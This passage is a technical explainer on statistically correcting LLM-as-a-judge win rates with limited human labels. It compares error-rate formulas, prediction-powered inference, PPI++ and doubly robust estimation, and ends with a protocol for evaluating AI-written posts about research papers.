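Suppose the same judge also gives the candidate 80% when simulating enthusiasts, again with a sensitivity of 0.95 but with a specificity of 0.70. The corrected win rate is then 0.50/0.65, or 77%, compared with 57% for engineers. An evaluator who reused the engineers' error rates would get 57% for both audiences and miss the 20-point difference.

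Reusing the judge's error rates for a new system saves labels (a label is one reader's choice on one pair). Lee and colleagues point out that the formula still works if the new system wins more or less often than the old one. But this assumes that the judge's chance of error depends only on which text readers prefer. If the new system writes longer or more polished posts, a judge that favors length or polish may make more mistakes.

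PRAgent's win rate with the simulated broad audience was 100%, so the judge chose PRAgent's post even for papers where the human annotators preferred the human post. If we treat the annotators as the audience, the judge's sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 0%. The formula's denominator is then zero, so the win rate can't be corrected.

Correcting a result with borrowed error rates can make it less accurate. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged biology answers from two models. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened the apparent gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

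The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that does no better than chance has a J of 0. Fiedler recommends reporting J for every system, along with the difference between systems.

Win rates may have the same problem. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with human votes between answers by Claude Opus 4 and those by other models. GPT-4o-mini agreed with 74% of the votes that favored Gemini 2.5 Flash over Claude, but with 44% of those that favored Qwen3-235B over Claude. Each figure comes from only about 25 votes, so chance may explain part of the gap.

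### How the correction widens the interval

The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labels, and that uncertainty belongs in the final interval. With $n$ pairs seen only by the judge, $m_1$ labelled pairs on which readers preferred the candidate and $m_0$ on which they preferred the reference, Lee and colleagues give the approximate standard error as

$$SE = \frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

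where $p$ is the observed win rate, $q_1$ is sensitivity and $q_0$ is specificity. Dividing by J is what makes a weak judge so costly. In the engineer example, J is 0.35, so every source of uncertainty grows almost threefold. With 1,000 pairs, 200 of them labelled, the corrected rate is 57% with an interval from about 41% to 73%.

The evaluator would get a better estimate from the 200 engineers' choices alone, which would give a win rate of about 57% with an interval from 50% to 64%. The formula does worse because it uses those choices only to measure the judge's errors, not to estimate the win rate directly.

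Lee and colleagues worked out when the formula beats human labels alone. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, even with unlimited judge verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the requirement, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval. For promotional posts, readers may disagree with one another too much for any judge to reach 0.85.

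The formula is more useful when the judge has an easier task. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points from different reviews of a paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, its sensitivity was 61/70 (0.87) and its specificity was 91/94 (0.97). To get an interval, the researchers drew new samples of papers and new values for both error rates 10,000 times, and applied the formula each time. An evaluator can get an interval for a win rate in the same way, without the equation above.

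### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe another way to combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels. For a win rate, it works as follows:

1. The judge compares all 1,000 pairs.
2. Real readers compare a random 200 of them.
3. The evaluator subtracts the readers' win rate from the judge's on those 200 pairs. If the judge gives the candidate 81% and readers give it 58%, the judge is 23 points too generous.
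4. The evaluator subtracts 23 points from the judge's win rate on the other 800 pairs. If that is 80%, the estimate is 57%.

The method works without a model of the judge's errors. Its standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of (judge} - \text{reader)}}{200} + \frac{\text{variance of judge}}{800}}.$$

If the judge and the readers nearly always agree, the first term is small and the 800 extra verdicts are almost as good as human ones. If they often disagree, the method can be less precise than using the readers' labels alone. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by adjusting the judge's weight. It starts from the readers' own win rate and adds only part of the judge's information, or almost none if the judge is useless.

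The table compares the methods for the judge in the example and for a much better judge. The true win rate is 57% in both columns, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

| Method | Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.40 | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, uncorrected | 80% ± 2.5 | 58% ± 3.1 |
| Error-rate formula | 57% ± 16 | 57% ± 7.5 |
| Readers' 200 choices alone | 57% ± 6.9 | 57% ± 6.9 |
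| Prediction-powered inference | 57% ± 7.2 | 57% ± 5.9 |
| PPI++ | 57% ± 6.3 | 57% ± 5.1 |

The weaker judge's uncorrected score has the narrowest interval in the table but is the furthest from the true value. PPI++ is the most precise of the corrected methods, but using the weaker judge narrows the interval only from 6.9 points to 6.3.

Chen, Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern with real votes. With 41 to 49 votes for each pair of models, the 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the error-rate formula and 27 to 30 with PPI++. About 45 votes alone would give an interval roughly 25 points wide by the usual formula, so the judges were apparently too weak to reduce the number of votes needed.

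Sood suggests using the judge's confidence as well as its choice. Suppose readers choose the candidate 60% of the time when the judge slightly prefers it, and 85% of the time when the judge strongly prefers it. The evaluator can assign those probabilities to the unlabelled pairs and average them to estimate the win rate. These percentages may change with text length or topic, so they need the same checks as the error rates.

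### How many labels are enough?

For a win rate near 50%, about 100 readers' choices give an interval of ±10 points, 200 give ±7, and 400 give ±5. A good judge reduces these numbers, but there is a limit. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates that to match the precision of $n^*$ human labels, an evaluator always needs at least

$$n^*(1 - R^2)$$

human labels, however many verdicts the judge provides. Here $R^2$ measures how well the judge predicts human ratings, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. In Kim's example, $R^2$ is 0.70 and the target is the precision of 200 labels. The study then needs 65 human labels if the judge rates 2,000 items, or 100 if it rates 400.

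Predicting preferences is usually harder than that. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.3% of human votes between chatbot answers. If both sides win about equally often, that agreement rate corresponds to an $R^2$ of only about 0.13, so matching the precision of 200 human labels still takes at least 173 of them alongside the judge's predictions. Dorner and colleagues also conclude from theory that the savings are limited. Correction can at most halve the number of labels required when the judge is no better at the task than the model under evaluation. In their experiments, it rarely saved that many.

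AI judges can help more when there are too few human comparisons to rank systems at all. *DIAL* (2026) combines up to 21 judges with a small set of human comparisons. With the smallest sets it tested, the ranking model couldn't be fitted to the human comparisons alone.

The labelled pairs must be a random sample. If the evaluator labels only pairs that look interesting, the judge's error on them may not match its error on the rest. The evaluator can sample some groups of pairs at a higher rate than others if the rates are set in advance and the results are weighted to match. For instance, the evaluator could label more of the pairs on which the judge changed its answer when the two texts were swapped. Kim finds that this kind of sampling saves at most about 13% of labels in the cases tested, and often much less. Choosing each new comparison based on earlier votes requires special methods,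 such as those in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

Human labels used to choose a judge shouldn't also be used to measure its accuracy. An evaluator who tries ten prompts on 50 pairs and keeps the best prompt will probably overestimate how well it works. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) therefore divides the human labels between building the candidate judges, fitting the correction and choosing among the results.

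### When the available readers aren't the audience

All these methods assume that the people providing labels represent the audience. Suppose an evaluator wants a win rate among engineers that weights students and working engineers equally, but 80% of the volunteers are students. If students choose the machine's post 70% of the time and working engineers choose it 40% of the time, the volunteers' average is 64% instead of the correct 55%.

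Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, address this problem with two models. The first predicts each reader's choice from the text, the reader's characteristics and the verdict of a judge given a matching persona. The second gives more weight to readers who are rarer in the sample than in the audience, and to readers who are more likely to drop out. The two combine as follows:

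$$\text{estimate} = \text{average prediction for the audience} + \text{average of } [\text{weight} \times (\text{real choice} - \text{prediction})]$$

The table applies this to the engineers. The "wrong" predictions are 80% for both groups, as an over-enthusiastic persona might give. "No weights" means every volunteer counts equally.

| Predictions | Weights | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
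|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | None | 55% | 0 | 55% |
| Wrong | Right | 80% | −25 | 55% |
| Wrong | None | 80% | −16 | 64% |

The method is called doubly robust because its estimate can still be accurate when either model is wrong, as long as the other is right. More precisely, the product of their errors has to be small, so two fairly good models can also be enough. The persona doesn't have to be accurate, but a better one improves the predictions.

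Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues tested the method on one entirely artificial dataset and two datasets of real conversations, PRISM and DICES. GPT-5 provided the "human" ratings of helpfulness for PRISM, while real people rated harmfulness for DICES. The researchers varied how unrepresentative the raters and conversations were, how many raters dropped out and how accurate the personas were. The table shows how often each method's 95% interval contained the right answer, which should be about 95% of the time.

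| Method | Artificial | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona ratings alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Human ratings alone | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI, a more flexible version | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust | 100% | 93% | 86% |

On the four-point scale in DICES, persona ratings alone were off by 0.34 on average, and the doubly robust estimate was off by 0.02. The doubly robust estimate's intervals were nearly twice as wide as RePPI's, which also made them more likely to contain the true value.

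Most of the persona ratings in these tests were artificial, made by adding errors to real ratings. On PRISM and DICES, the intervals were fully reliable only when the personas' correlation with human ratings was at least 0.65. Personas from actual models had lower correlations, 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o mini, but some gave intervals about as reliable as those from artificial personas with a correlation of 0.6.

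The method also assumes that a working engineer in the sample would choose the way a similar engineer outside it would. If the sample has no working engineers, weighting can't supply their opinions. The experiments used ratings of single responses, so it is still unknown how well the method works on pairwise choices between posts.

### Who should choose, and what to measure

Labels for a professional audience should come from working professionals, and labels for a broad audience from people without training in the subject. Both groups should choose the text they prefer themselves instead of guessing what the persona would like. People's claims to expertise are unreliable, so the evaluator should check them with a few factual questions.

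Having one reader judge each of 200 pairs is usually better than having five readers judge each of 40, because the pairs differ from one another. Adding a second reader for some pairs shows how often people agree. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, warn that evaluators often merge several ratings into one "correct" label even when the criterion has several valid interpretations. Calculating the win rate as the share of individual choices keeps that disagreement.

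A preference may still be the wrong thing to measure, because people may not click on what they say they prefer. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of how content gets cited by AI search tools, recommends always keeping one measure that doesn't depend on a judge, such as clicks.

Clicks require large samples, though. An evaluator needs about 3,800 views of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the click rate from 2% to 3%. The two versions also need the same image and a random audience, which the RedNote trial didn't have. If the post is meant to explain a paper, a few comprehension questions are a better test than clicks.

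### A protocol for posts about research papers

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a system's posts about machine-learning papers beat human ones with engineers and enthusiasts.

1. Collect 550 recent papers, each with a human-written post as the reference output. Have the system write a post about each paper, and use the same image for both posts.
2. Write one question for both audiences, such as "Which post would you rather read?" Give the judge and the human readers the same question, so that only the audience changes.
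3. Use 50 papers to choose the judge and its prompts, with labels from both groups of readers. Prefer a judge from a different model family than the writer. Then fix the prompts and set these papers aside.
4. Have the judge compare the other 500 pairs in both orders for each audience, which takes 2,000 calls. Count split decisions as ties, and record how many there are.
5. Draw 200 of the 500 pairs at random. Recruit 25 engineers and 25 enthusiasts, and give each person 10 pairs in random order, without saying who wrote what. This provides one choice per pair for each audience and a second choice on 50 pairs.
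6. Estimate each audience's win rate with PPI++. For the interval, resample readers as well as papers, because one person's 10 choices aren't independent.
7. Show another 200 enthusiasts one post each, half of them the machine's and half the human one, and ask questions about the paper. This is enough to detect a difference of about 20 points in the share who answer a question correctly.

The results might look like this, with approximate intervals that ignore differences between individual readers:

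| | Engineers | Enthusiasts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, 300 unlabelled pairs | 78% | 88% |
| Judge, 200 labelled pairs | 77% | 87% |
| Readers, same 200 pairs | 60% | 66% |
| Judge's J | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Corrected win rate | 60% | 66% |
| 95% interval | 54–67% | 60–73% |

Readers in both groups prefer the machine's posts, but by much less than the judge's scores suggest. The gap between the audiences also shrinks from 10 points to 6. If the two estimates are independent, the interval for that gap runs from about −3 to 15 points, so the evaluator shouldn't claim that the system does better with enthusiasts. Reliably detecting a 6-point difference would take almost five times as many labels.

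With J this low, the judge contributed little. The corrected rates are almost the same as the readers' own, and the evaluator could have skipped the judge without losing much precision. With a J of 0.75, the judge's verdicts would have been worth collecting.

The report should include the raw and corrected win rates, their intervals and what those intervals account for, and the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each audience. It should also give the exact prompts and model version, the source of the references, the number of split decisions, and how the evaluator recruited readers and sampled pairs. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adds that authors should say whether the model evaluated other models' output or labelled existing text. Fiedler advises making a weaker claim when J is low, rather than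 choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

If a better judge becomes available, the evaluator can run it on the same 200 labelled pairs without recruiting more readers. But the evaluator needs to collect new human choices for each new version of the writing system, because its posts may mislead the judge in different ways.
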